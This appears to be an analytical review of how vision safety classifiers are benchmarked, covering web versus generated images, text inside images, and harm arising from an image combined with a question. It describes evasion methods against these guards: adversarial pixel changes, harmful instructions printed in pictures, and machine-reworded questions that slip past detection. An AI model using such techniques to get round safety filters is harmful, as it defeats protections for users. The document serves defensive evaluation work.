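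For sexual content, 69% of the web images were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated ones. That difference would lower F1 on the generated images even if a classifier's error rates stayed the same, but it can explain at most 0.06 of the drop for NSFW_Detector and for Stable Diffusion's filter, which both fell by more than 0.10. NSFW_Detector may also have scored better on the web images because it was trained on an earlier LAION collection.

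In other categories, the share of unsafe images affects F1 much more. On hate, GPT-4V's F1 was 0.556 for web images, 22% of which were unsafe, and 0.254 for generated images, 10% of which were unsafe. Across both types, it caught 85.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. If those rates held for each type, its F1 would be about 0.50 on web images and 0.30 on generated ones, so the difference in the share of unsafe images could produce about two thirds of the gap.

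A high share of unsafe images can also hide a classifier's weakness. Q16 was trained on collected images, yet its F1 on shocking images was higher for generated pictures (0.836) than for web images (0.630). Flagging every generated picture in that category would have scored 0.835, because 72% of them were unsafe. Flagging every web image in the category would have scored only 0.421.

Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V scored almost the same on web images (0.712) as on generated ones (0.707). LLaVA, an open general model, scored much higher on generated images (0.634) than on web images (0.426). A model can therefore score about equally on both kinds of image, or higher on generated ones even without being trained as a guard.

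### What PerspectiveVision gained

Qu and colleagues then trained their own classifiers, called PerspectiveVision, on 80% of the benchmark. The main version is a fine-tuned LLaVA. Two others use CLIP. One trains small classifiers on CLIP's image features, and the other adjusts the text that CLIP compares with each image.

The new LLaVA reached an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20% of the benchmark, where GPT-4V scored 0.717. The researchers also tested it on five outside datasets, and two of those results are the most useful for comparing the two kinds of image:

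| Classifier | SMID (collected images) | MultiHeaded dataset (generated images) |
|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision, LLaVA | 0.557 | 0.675 |
| PerspectiveVision, CLIP with small classifiers | 0.365 | 0.654 |
| PerspectiveVision, CLIP with adjusted text | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4V | 0.532 | 0.577 |

The team credits LLaVA's lead on the MultiHeaded dataset to the many generated images in its training data. But the version of CLIP with adjusted text learned from the same images and did worse than GPT-4V, so generated training images weren't enough on their own. The team doesn't report a version trained on only one kind of image, which would be needed to measure what the mixture contributed.

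The average over the outside datasets is also fragile. The paper gives 0.836 for the new LLaVA and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the plain averages of the five published scores are 0.815 and 0.789. An earlier version of the paper, *UnsafeBench* (2024), included a sixth dataset, of hate symbols. GPT-4V did much better on that dataset and had the higher average in that version.

The gain in robustness was larger. The researchers added tiny changes to images, either random noise or changes calculated to make a classifier fail, and measured how often its verdict stayed correct. Before the extra training, LLaVA averaged 72.5% on web images and 66.6% on generated ones. Afterwards, it averaged 95.2% on images from the benchmark's test split and 91.2% on the outside generated images. Here too, the team didn't separate the effect of generated images from that of safety training in general.

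### Newer tests

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same vision guard on different shares of generated images. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, tested mixtures of real and synthetic images for ordinary image classification. They caution that the two kinds aren't necessarily equivalent for training, but recognising an object is a different task from applying a safety policy.

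*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on transfer from web images to generated ones. The researchers trained an image guard on pictures from LAION-400M, which was collected in 2021, before image generators became popular. The guard's accuracy was 92.0% on a test from the same source and 91.3% on a hand-labelled test of 650 real and 2,213 generated images.

The second score sets a useful minimum. Even if SafeVision had judged all 650 real images correctly, it must have been right about at least 89% of the generated ones:

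(0.913 × 2,863 − 650) / 2,213 ≈ 0.887

A guard can therefore do well on generated images after safety training on web images, although the general model that SafeVision started from may have seen some generated images. The result doesn't show that the guard judges both kinds of image equally well, because the two tests have different categories. GPT-4o scored 8.6 points below SafeVision on the first test and 15.5 below it on the second.

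Training a classifier on generated images doesn't guarantee good results on later ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images and no photographs. The classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project, apparently the same MultiHeaded classifier that was trained on generated images, agreed with 73.5% of the labels, compared with 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's filter and 89.2% for a tool called Moderation API.

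*GuardianBench* (2026) tests the safety of general models by giving them rendered scenes, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction for a robot. It repeated the test with 50 real photographs and new instructions, and 16 models got an average of 49.4% of the pairs right, so the models failed on photographs too. These models weren't guards, but a guard's developer could run the same kind of check with little effort.

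### Style

Qu and colleagues looked for a cause by grouping the images that classifiers had misjudged. Two features stood out among the misjudged generated images: artistic styles, such as painted nudity, and grids of several small pictures.

To test these features, the team took realistic unsafe web images that the classifiers had judged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and rearranged it into grids of three sizes. They removed cases where the editing had changed the content, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style became stronger or the grid larger.

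This is direct evidence that style can cause misses, because the scene stayed the same. But the test was small, used older classifiers, and had no control in which Stable Diffusion redrew the images in a photographic style, so some of the errors could come from the editing itself. The team also acknowledges that people disagree about whether an artistic depiction of harm is unsafe, so a classifier with a narrower policy might be right to pass a painting.

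Neither feature is specific to generated images, since a scanned oil painting can have the same style and a page of thumbnails from a photo shoot can have the same layout. Guards trained on varied artwork might therefore avoid some of these mistakes without any generated images in their training data. Photorealistic generated images may also cause fewer of these mistakes.

### Softened harm and labels copied from prompts

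Generators may also soften or exaggerate harm. A softened image gives a guard less to detect, while an exaggerated one, with more blood than a real injury would produce, may be easier to classify than a photograph. Exaggeration could explain why LLaVA did better on generated images, but UnsafeBench has no severity ratings to test this.

Softening may be becoming less common, at least in open models. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts through 17 open image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year.

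The main experiment by Friedrich and colleagues gives an idea of how many images a developer could mislabel by copying labels from the prompts. Of the 10,000 test prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, but the overall results imply that only about 18% to 29% of those produced an image that LlavaGuard rated unsafe. If a developer had labelled every image from an adversarial prompt as unsafe, at least 70% of those labels would have conflicted with LlavaGuard's ratings.

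A developer who wrote direct descriptions of harm for a more capable generator would probably get fewer mismatches. The numbers show that prompts can be poor labels, but no experiment here measured how much worse a guard becomes when trained on them. People labelled the finished pictures in UnsafeBench, so the gaps in its scores can't come from test labels based on mismatched prompts. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) also had people label the images for a training set of 68,000 real and generated pictures.

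### When a classifier learns origin instead of harm

*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a model that associates an object with its usual background. A guard could similarly associate harm with generated images if most of the harmful images in its training data were generated.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 100 generated images, 90 of them harmful, and 100 photographs, 10 of them harmful. A classifier that flags every generated image and passes every photograph labels 180 of the 200 correctly, or 90%. If it can reach only 85% early in training by recognizing injuries and weapons, it gets a better training score by learning to tell generated images from photographs.

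This classifier would be useless on new images. If half the photographs it received were harmful, it would miss all of them. If half the generated images were safe, it would flag all of those too. Adding safe generated images to the training data makes the shortcut less accurate:

| Training set | Harmful generated | Safe generated | Harmful photographs | Safe photographs | Accuracy of judging by origin |
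|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| With 80 more safe generated images | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 64% |
| With 800 more safe generated images | 90 | 810 | 10 | 90 | 18% |

With 80 more images, recognising injuries and weapons becomes the better strategy. But origin is still a clue, because 50% of the generated images are harmful and only 10% of the photographs are. Origin stops being a clue when the harmful share is the same for generated images and photographs, which here requires 810 safe generated images. If 80 more harmful photographs were available, the developer could add them to the second set instead and make the shares equal with far fewer images.

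The safe images also need to come from the same generators as the harmful ones and show similar scenes. If every harmful image came from FLUX and every safe one from Imagen, the classifier could learn to tell the generators apart instead of recognizing harmful content.

In some UnsafeBench categories, the proportion of unsafe images differs between generated and web images. In the shocking category, 457 of 637 generated images are unsafe, compared with 137 of 514 web images. A classifier that labeled every generated image unsafe and every web image safe would be right for 72% of the images in that category. In the hate category, web images are more often unsafe than generated ones. When Qu and colleagues trained PerspectiveVision, they balanced safe and unsafe examples overall, but they don't describe balancing them separately for generated and web images.

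Classifiers can detect whether an image is real or generated. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes images generated from the captions of real ones, so that both kinds had similar content. A standard image classifier scored 0.80 at telling them apart. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a detector that uses existing vision encoders without changing them. After training on only 10,000 images, it recognised 98.3% of real photographs and 94.2% of images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The encoders' output therefore already contained information about origin, and a guard built on a similar encoder could learn to use it even if it wasn't trained to detect origin.

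People who review a dataset may not notice the clue. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell difficult photographs from Midjourney images and were right 54% of the time. Visible flaws also vary a lot between images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the share of people who recognised an image as generated ranged from 32% to 99%.

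The signs that an image was generated are also unreliable. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images, shows that even mild image processing makes detectors of generated images much less accurate, mainly because they mistake real images for generated ones. A guard that has learned to associate generated images with harm could therefore flag a harmless photograph after a messaging app compresses it.

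None of these studies shows that a vision guard relies on whether an image is a photograph or generated. A developer could test this by generating a counterpart to each photograph from its caption, having people label both pictures, and keeping only the pairs with matching labels. If the guard flagged the generated pictures more often than the photographs among the safe pairs, it would be reacting to how the images were made or drawn, since neither picture in a pair would be harmful.

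## Text inside images and harm that arises only in combination

A guard that classifies photographs and generated images equally well can still miss harm that isn't visible in the scene. A user can photograph a threatening note, print a sentence across a picture, or combine a question with an image of an object when each seems harmless alone.

### Four cases

| Case | Picture | Words | What the guard has to do |
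|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful picture | A close-up of a badly broken leg | None | Recognise the scene |
| Harmful words shown in a picture | A note on a noticeboard | The note reads "Pay up or we break your windows" | Read the words |
| Words that change what a picture means | A pigsty | "The new neighbours have settled in", printed across the picture | Read the words and relate them to the scene |
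| An image and a question that are harmful only together | A disabled driver's parking permit | The user types "Can you make one with my name on it?" | Relate the picture to the user's text |

The note and pigsty examples are text-in-image harm because the harm depends on words inside the picture. The pigsty example is also combined harm, as is the parking permit example, because in both the picture and the words are each harmless alone.

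An ordinary threat is easily mistaken for combined harm. NVIDIA's launch post for Nemotron 3 illustrates the idea with an image of a kitchen knife and a user who writes that they will harm someone with it. That message is a threat even without the image, so a text guard could flag it. The permit example is combined harm because a text guard would find only a polite request in the question, and an image guard would find only a permit.

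The four cases also need different training images, and only the broken leg requires a disturbing one. Software can print harmful words on a plain background, and examples of combined harm can use ordinary photographs, so neither needs an image generator that will draw violence. The text is scarcer than the images. *CrossGuard* (Zhang, Li and Lu, 2025) attributes the shortage of combined-harm data to the careful manual work that such pairs often require.

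Printed words are only a partial substitute for the text in real images. A real note may be handwritten, creased or photographed at an angle, and a phone screenshot may contain several hundred small words.

Small text also has to stay legible after resizing. NVIDIA's guards resize each image to 896 by 896 pixels, so in a line of 90 characters across the full width, each character would be about 10 pixels wide. Meta's model card and paper conflict on the image size for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which affects whether the guard can read a screenshot at all. Each character would be 2.5 pixels wide at the model card's size, which is unreadable, or about 12 if the four larger chunks in the paper form a square.

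### What the developers document

Meta documents the least about text in images. Chi and colleagues name no text-in-image set in Llama Guard 3 Vision's training data and report no test on one. For Llama Guard 4, Meta lists multi-image examples and multilingual text as additions, but no text-in-image set. Some of Meta's training images probably contain words anyway, because photographs of shops, packaging and streets usually do, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether any of those words were harmful.

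Chi and colleagues tested two other kinds of attack, one that alters an image's pixels and one that adds a string of characters to the text. With small pixel changes, the guard passed 70% of harmful prompts as safe, up from 21%, and 22% of harmful answers, up from 6%. These tests measure resistance to deliberate interference but not whether the guard can read a note in an image.

The *ShieldGemma 2* report more explicitly excludes harm that arises from combining a picture with overlaid text from the guard's scope, so Google doesn't claim that the guard can judge the pigsty example. The guard also doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't judge the request about the permit.

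Google's position on plainly harmful words is less clear. The limitation covers interplay, which a page of typed bomb-making instructions doesn't involve. Such a page seems to violate the dangerous content policy, which prohibits any image content that facilitates real-world harm, but Google reports no test on such images.

NVIDIA provides the most documentation on this. Its launch post lists synthetic "jailbreak" prompts or images among the training data, and some of the human-annotated images for version 3.5 are text on a plain background. The training data also includes safe documents and charts, so it has benign images with text for comparison. NVIDIA does not say how many harmful images contain text.

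| Case | Meta's guards | ShieldGemma 2 | NVIDIA's guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words shown in a picture | No training set or test named | Within the policies, but no test reported | Some training images consist of text; FigStep score for Nemotron 3 |
| Words that change what a picture means | No training set or test named | Out of scope | No separate score |
| Image and question harmful only together | Ambiguous prompts discussed, but no separate score | Can't read the question | Discussed in the launch post, but no separate score |

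### Scores on tests with only harmful items

NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, two public sets of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues describe FigStep as 500 requests in 10 categories, each with the harmful instruction written inside the picture. They describe MM-SafetyBench as malicious images with benign text questions, across 13 scenarios. Google cites MM-SafetyBench as evidence that pictures and overlaid words can be harmful together. The benchmark's overall score therefore mixes several of the four cases.

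NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 has an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.86 on FigStep, and an accuracy of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.73 on MM-SafetyBench. On its Hugging Face card for Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench.

An F1 above 0.7 may look respectable, but it means something different on a test with no safe items. The guard can't raise a false alarm on such a test, so its precision is 1 as long as it flags anything. Its accuracy is the share of items it flags, which is also its recall, *r*. The usual formula for F1 then becomes:

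F1 = 2 × 1 × *r* / (1 + *r*) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

Recall here is therefore exactly F1 / (2 − F1), the expression that gave Llama Guard 3 Vision's minimum recall. Nemotron 3.5's F1 of 0.71 gives a recall of 0.71 / 1.29, or 0.55, so it missed about 45% of the harmful items.

| Guard | Test | Accuracy (= recall) | Published F1 | F1 from the formula | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 | FigStep | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 24% |
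| Nemotron 3 | MM-SafetyBench | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 44% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | MM-SafetyBench | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Coin toss | Any all-harmful test | 0.50 | – | 0.67 | 50% |
| Flags everything | Any all-harmful test | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0% |

The 0.01 difference for Nemotron 3 on MM-SafetyBench is too small to matter, though rounding can't explain it. It matters more that a coin toss scores 0.67, only 0.04 below Nemotron 3.5.

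NVIDIA's guards wrongly flagged only about 6% of the document images in DocVQA, so they are not guessing at random. For Nemotron 3, that figure and the 76% recall on FigStep suggest that the guard does more than flag any image containing text. The comparison is rough, though, because an invoice looks quite different from a sentence on a plain background.

The misses on MM-SafetyBench also have more than one possible cause. The guard may fail to read the words in the image, fail to connect them to the question, or follow a policy that permits some of what the benchmark counts as harmful. NVIDIA doesn't break the score down by scenario or type of image, so readers can't tell which cause matters most.

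The launch post makes these results look better than they are. NVIDIA reports an average accuracy of 84% in multimodal tests of harmful content, but the caption of the accompanying chart equates accuracy with F1. Nemotron 3 averages 82% F1 but only 72% accuracy across VLGuard, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep.

NVIDIA also credits the model's multilingual results partly to its ability to interpret text inside images in different languages. But the multilingual benchmarks it lists contain text prompts, not pictures of text, so they don't test this ability.

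The Hugging Face card for Nemotron 3.5 has no scores for FigStep or for RTVLM, another image benchmark, on which Nemotron 3 had an accuracy of 0.74 but an F1 of only 0.38. A second card for version 3.5, on NVIDIA's own site, lists 0.76 and 0.86 for FigStep, but that card and NVIDIA's API page both repeat Nemotron 3's scores. It is therefore unknown whether version 3.5 is better or worse than Nemotron 3 at reading harmful words in pictures.

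### CrossGuard's training set

Zhang and colleagues trained a guard specifically on text-in-image and combined harm. They started with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general vision-language model from 2023, and trained it to classify requests using only 1,616 examples from five sources:

| Source | Picture | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Harmful words | Request that refers to the picture | Harmful |
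| BeaverTails | Ordinary photograph | Openly harmful question | Harmful |
| VLGuard training set | Harmful picture without words | Request about the picture | Harmful |
| ImpForge | Ordinary photograph | Machine-written question that seems harmless alone | Harmful |
| VQAv2 | Ordinary photograph | Ordinary question | Safe |

ImpForge is the team's own system for producing examples of combined harm. It matches openly harmful questions with real, harmless photographs from public collections. A language model then rewords each question so that the harm depends on the photograph.

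The label is the weak point of this method, because it comes from the original question. If the new wording removes the harm, the training set will contain an innocent request labeled harmful. This may have happened in one of the published examples, which began as a question about injuring someone without leaving bruises. The new version pairs a picture of rubber mallets with a question a carpenter might also ask, which is in effect what material would suit a tool for hitting things without much damage. Zhang and colleagues describe automated scores for the reworded questions, but not a human check of the finished pairs.

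The safe examples have a different weakness. VQAv2 consists of everyday questions about everyday photographs, such as what colour a bus is. These teach the guard not to flag ordinary use, but few resemble the harmful examples. The set would be harder if it included a homeowner asking how to remove their own broken lock, or a cake recipe in the same typeface as the harmful instructions.

The missing recipe matters because a classifier can learn a shortcut from layout, just as it can from an image's origin. If nearly every training picture of typed words on a plain background is harmful, the guard can do well by recognising the background without reading the words.

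### What CrossGuard caught

The team tested CrossGuard on five sets of harmful requests, including SIUO, which has 167 handwritten cases of combined harm. The table below gives the percentage of harmful items that each model missed on four of the sets.

| Test | Main kind of harm | Llama Guard 3 Vision | LlavaGuard | GPT-4o | CrossGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Words shown in a picture | 50.4 | 90.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
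| MM-SafetyBench | Mixed | 66.9 | 83.1 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| SIUO | Picture and question together | 89.8 | 90.4 | 48.9 | 5.4 |
| VLGuard | Harmful pictures or requests | 74.9 | 32.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

The scores for Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard are reordered here because they don't match the column headings in the published table. The paper's text gives Llama Guard 3 Vision's miss rate on SIUO as 89.8%, which is 150 of the 167 cases. The other figures also correspond to whole numbers of items only in the corrected order.

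Llama Guard 3 Vision caught about half of the harmful text inside images, even though Meta names no training set for it. Its base model can read text, and the guard evidently kept some of that ability. It caught only a tenth of the harm that arises from an image and a question together, so reading text in an image and relating an image to a question seem to be separate skills. LlavaGuard's poor results are less surprising, because it is an image guard and most of these tests depend on text.

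The team's test of ImpForge gives a more direct comparison. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 47.6% of the openly harmful questions when they were paired with matching photographs, and 97.2% after ImpForge reworded the questions. The topics were the same, so most of the increase came from the wording. Some of the extra misses may be correct decisions, though, if the rewording made other questions as harmless as the one about mallets.

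The results for GPT-4o aren't directly comparable with those for the guards. Zhang and colleagues counted a guard's "safe" label as a miss, but they counted any GPT-4o answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. GPT-4o answered the mallet question with harmless remarks about plastic and rubber, which this method would count as a failure. GPT-4o's true rate of harmful answers on SIUO could therefore be well below 48.9%.

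CrossGuard's near-perfect FigStep score is weak evidence because its training set also included FigStep examples. The team calls this an in-domain test. One miss in 500 items would be 0.20%, but the published miss rate is 0.21%, so the researchers may have removed the training items before testing. The remaining items would still have the same layout as the ones used in training.

SIUO is a much better test because people wrote its cases by hand and CrossGuard wasn't trained on them. CrossGuard missed 9 of the 167 cases. With so few cases, its miss rate on similar requests could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%, but that's still far below Llama Guard 3 Vision's 90%.

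Zhang and colleagues call the three outside tests "diverse and non-synthetic" and cite them as evidence that the guard works beyond synthetic data. That description is doubtful for MM-SafetyBench, because Singh and colleagues believe it consists largely of generated images.

### What the extra examples changed

To measure the effect of the combined-harm data, the team trained a version of CrossGuard without the ImpForge examples. That version missed 60.3% of the SIUO cases, compared with 5.4% for the full version, and did worse on all the other tests. Machine-written questions about ordinary photographs can therefore teach a guard to catch combined harm in examples written by people.

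The size of the improvement is hard to explain by data volume alone, although the paper doesn't specify whether the team replaced the missing examples. A more serious alternative explanation is that the ImpForge examples made the guard more likely to flag vague questions in general. Results on SIUO can't rule this out because the team counts all 167 cases as harmful, so flagging more of them can only improve the score.

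For text in images, the team didn't report a similar experiment with a version trained without the FigStep examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown.

Another experiment compared ImpForge with two simpler ways of getting a model to reword harmful questions. ImpForge's questions got past more of the tested models. This shows that they were harder to detect, but not that they were better training data. Testing that would have required training a guard on each of the three sets and comparing the results.

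The evidence on false positives is limited. Zhang and colleagues ran the guards on harmless questions from MMBench, a general test of vision-language models, and plotted the share that each guard let through. CrossGuard did well, while two other detectors, JailDAM and HiddenDetect, blocked many of the questions. The text gives no figure for CrossGuard's false positive rate.

MMBench also wasn't designed to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A guard that had learned to flag every "How do I remove this?" could still pass nearly all of it, because general knowledge questions rarely take that form. That guard might block a driver who photographs a flat tyre and asks how to get it off. VLGuard includes safe requests about unsafe images, but Zhang and colleagues report only the miss rate on that dataset.

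### Outside scores for the Llama guards

Some images in the *GuardTrace-VL* test contain text. The guard has to judge each question together with a model's reasoning and final answer. Llama Guard 4 had a higher average F1 on this test than Llama Guard 3 Vision. The table below shows F1 for the test's four parts. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, shows the F1 of a guard that flags every item.

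| Part | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | GuardTrace-VL | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval-VL | 69.7 | 76.0 | 93.3 | 70.0 |
| HADES-Eval | 71.1 | 76.8 | 95.9 | 74.4 |
| MM-Eval | 76.2 | 84.5 | 91.3 | 66.1 |
| MMJ-Eval | 76.6 | 81.1 | 92.4 | 70.5 |

S-Eval-VL comes from a pipeline that presents questions in four ways: as text alone, with an irrelevant picture, with a matching picture, or as words inside a picture, as in FigStep. Llama Guard 3 Vision did slightly worse on S-Eval-VL than a guard that flags everything. Llama Guard 4 beat that baseline in all four parts, though by only 2 points on HADES-Eval.

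The published accuracy, F1 and label counts for S-Eval-VL are enough to work out the errors. Llama Guard 3 Vision had an accuracy of 60.83%, so it was wrong on 235 of the 600 items:

- An F1 of 69.68% with 235 errors implies about 270 correct flags.
- There were 323 harmful items, so it missed about 53, or 16%.
- The other 182 errors were false alarms, or 66% of the 277 safe items.

The same calculation for Llama Guard 4 gives a miss rate of about 18% and a false positive rate of about 40%. (It doesn't work for MM-Eval, where Llama Guard 3 Vision's scores imply 251 correct flags but the published counts include only 247 harmful items.)

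These results are almost the opposite of those on most other tests, where Meta's guards flag too little. The likely reason is that *GuardTrace-VL* counts an item as safe if the model rejects a harmful request or offers a reasonable alternative. A guard that reacts to the harmful question will still flag such items, which would count as a false alarm here but as a correct flag in prompt classification.

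The reasoning also makes the test a poor measure of how well the guard reads text in images. A model that receives an image of a harmful instruction will often repeat the instruction in its reasoning, so the guard can find the harm there without using the image.

One of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers replaced each picture with a machine-written caption and gave the result to text-only guards. The best of them scored 88.9 on MMJ-Eval, compared with 92.4 for GuardTrace-VL with the actual pictures. Seeing the pictures may have helped, but a text guard scored nearly as well without them.

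The paper doesn't report separate scores for the four ways of presenting a question. Those scores would be more informative about text in images than the overall F1, especially if they covered the questions without the reasoning and answers.

### What adequate evidence would contain

A developer could test whether a guard can read harmful words in images by presenting the same messages twice, once as typed text and once inside a picture. Suppose the guard flags 90 of 100 threats when a user types them but only 60 when they appear in photographs of notes. The policy and wording are the same, so the 30 extra misses must come from the change to pictures. The 60% recall on photographs alone wouldn't show whether the guard failed to read the notes or read them but didn't classify them as threats.

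The test also needs benign images with text in the same formats. Handwritten threats should be matched with handwritten shopping lists, and harmful instructions on a plain background with recipes on the same background. Some of the benign images should contain alarming words, such as a poison label, a helpline poster or a news article that quotes a threat. About 200 benign images of each type would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 5% to within roughly 3 percentage points.

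For combined harm, the developer can cross two pictures with two questions so that only one of the four pairs is harmful:

| | "Can you make one with my name on it?" | "What does this say?" |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled driver's parking permit | Harmful | Safe |
| Birthday invitation | Safe | Safe |

A guard that uses only the question gives the permit and the invitation the same label when the question is the same, so it must get at least one image-question pair wrong. A guard that uses only the picture fails for the same reason. A guard that flags nothing would still be right on three of the four pairs, so the developer should count a group as correct only if the guard gets all four right. The same design works for words that change what a picture means, with the sentence printed across the picture instead of typed by the user.

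The training data needs a similar breakdown. For each of the four cases, a developer could publish the number of harmful and benign examples, the languages, and whether the words came from photographs, screenshots or software. To measure what the text-in-image examples contributed, the developer could train a second guard of the same kind with those examples replaced by an equal number of others. At least one test should come from a source not used in training, as SIUO did for CrossGuard.

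A clear statement that a guard doesn't cover a case, like Google's, is more useful than an average score over mixed benchmarks. A developer who knows that an image guard can't classify overlaid text can extract the words with separate software and send them to a text guard. That would probably catch the note about breaking windows, but not the pigsty or the parking permit, which need a guard that processes the picture and the words together.
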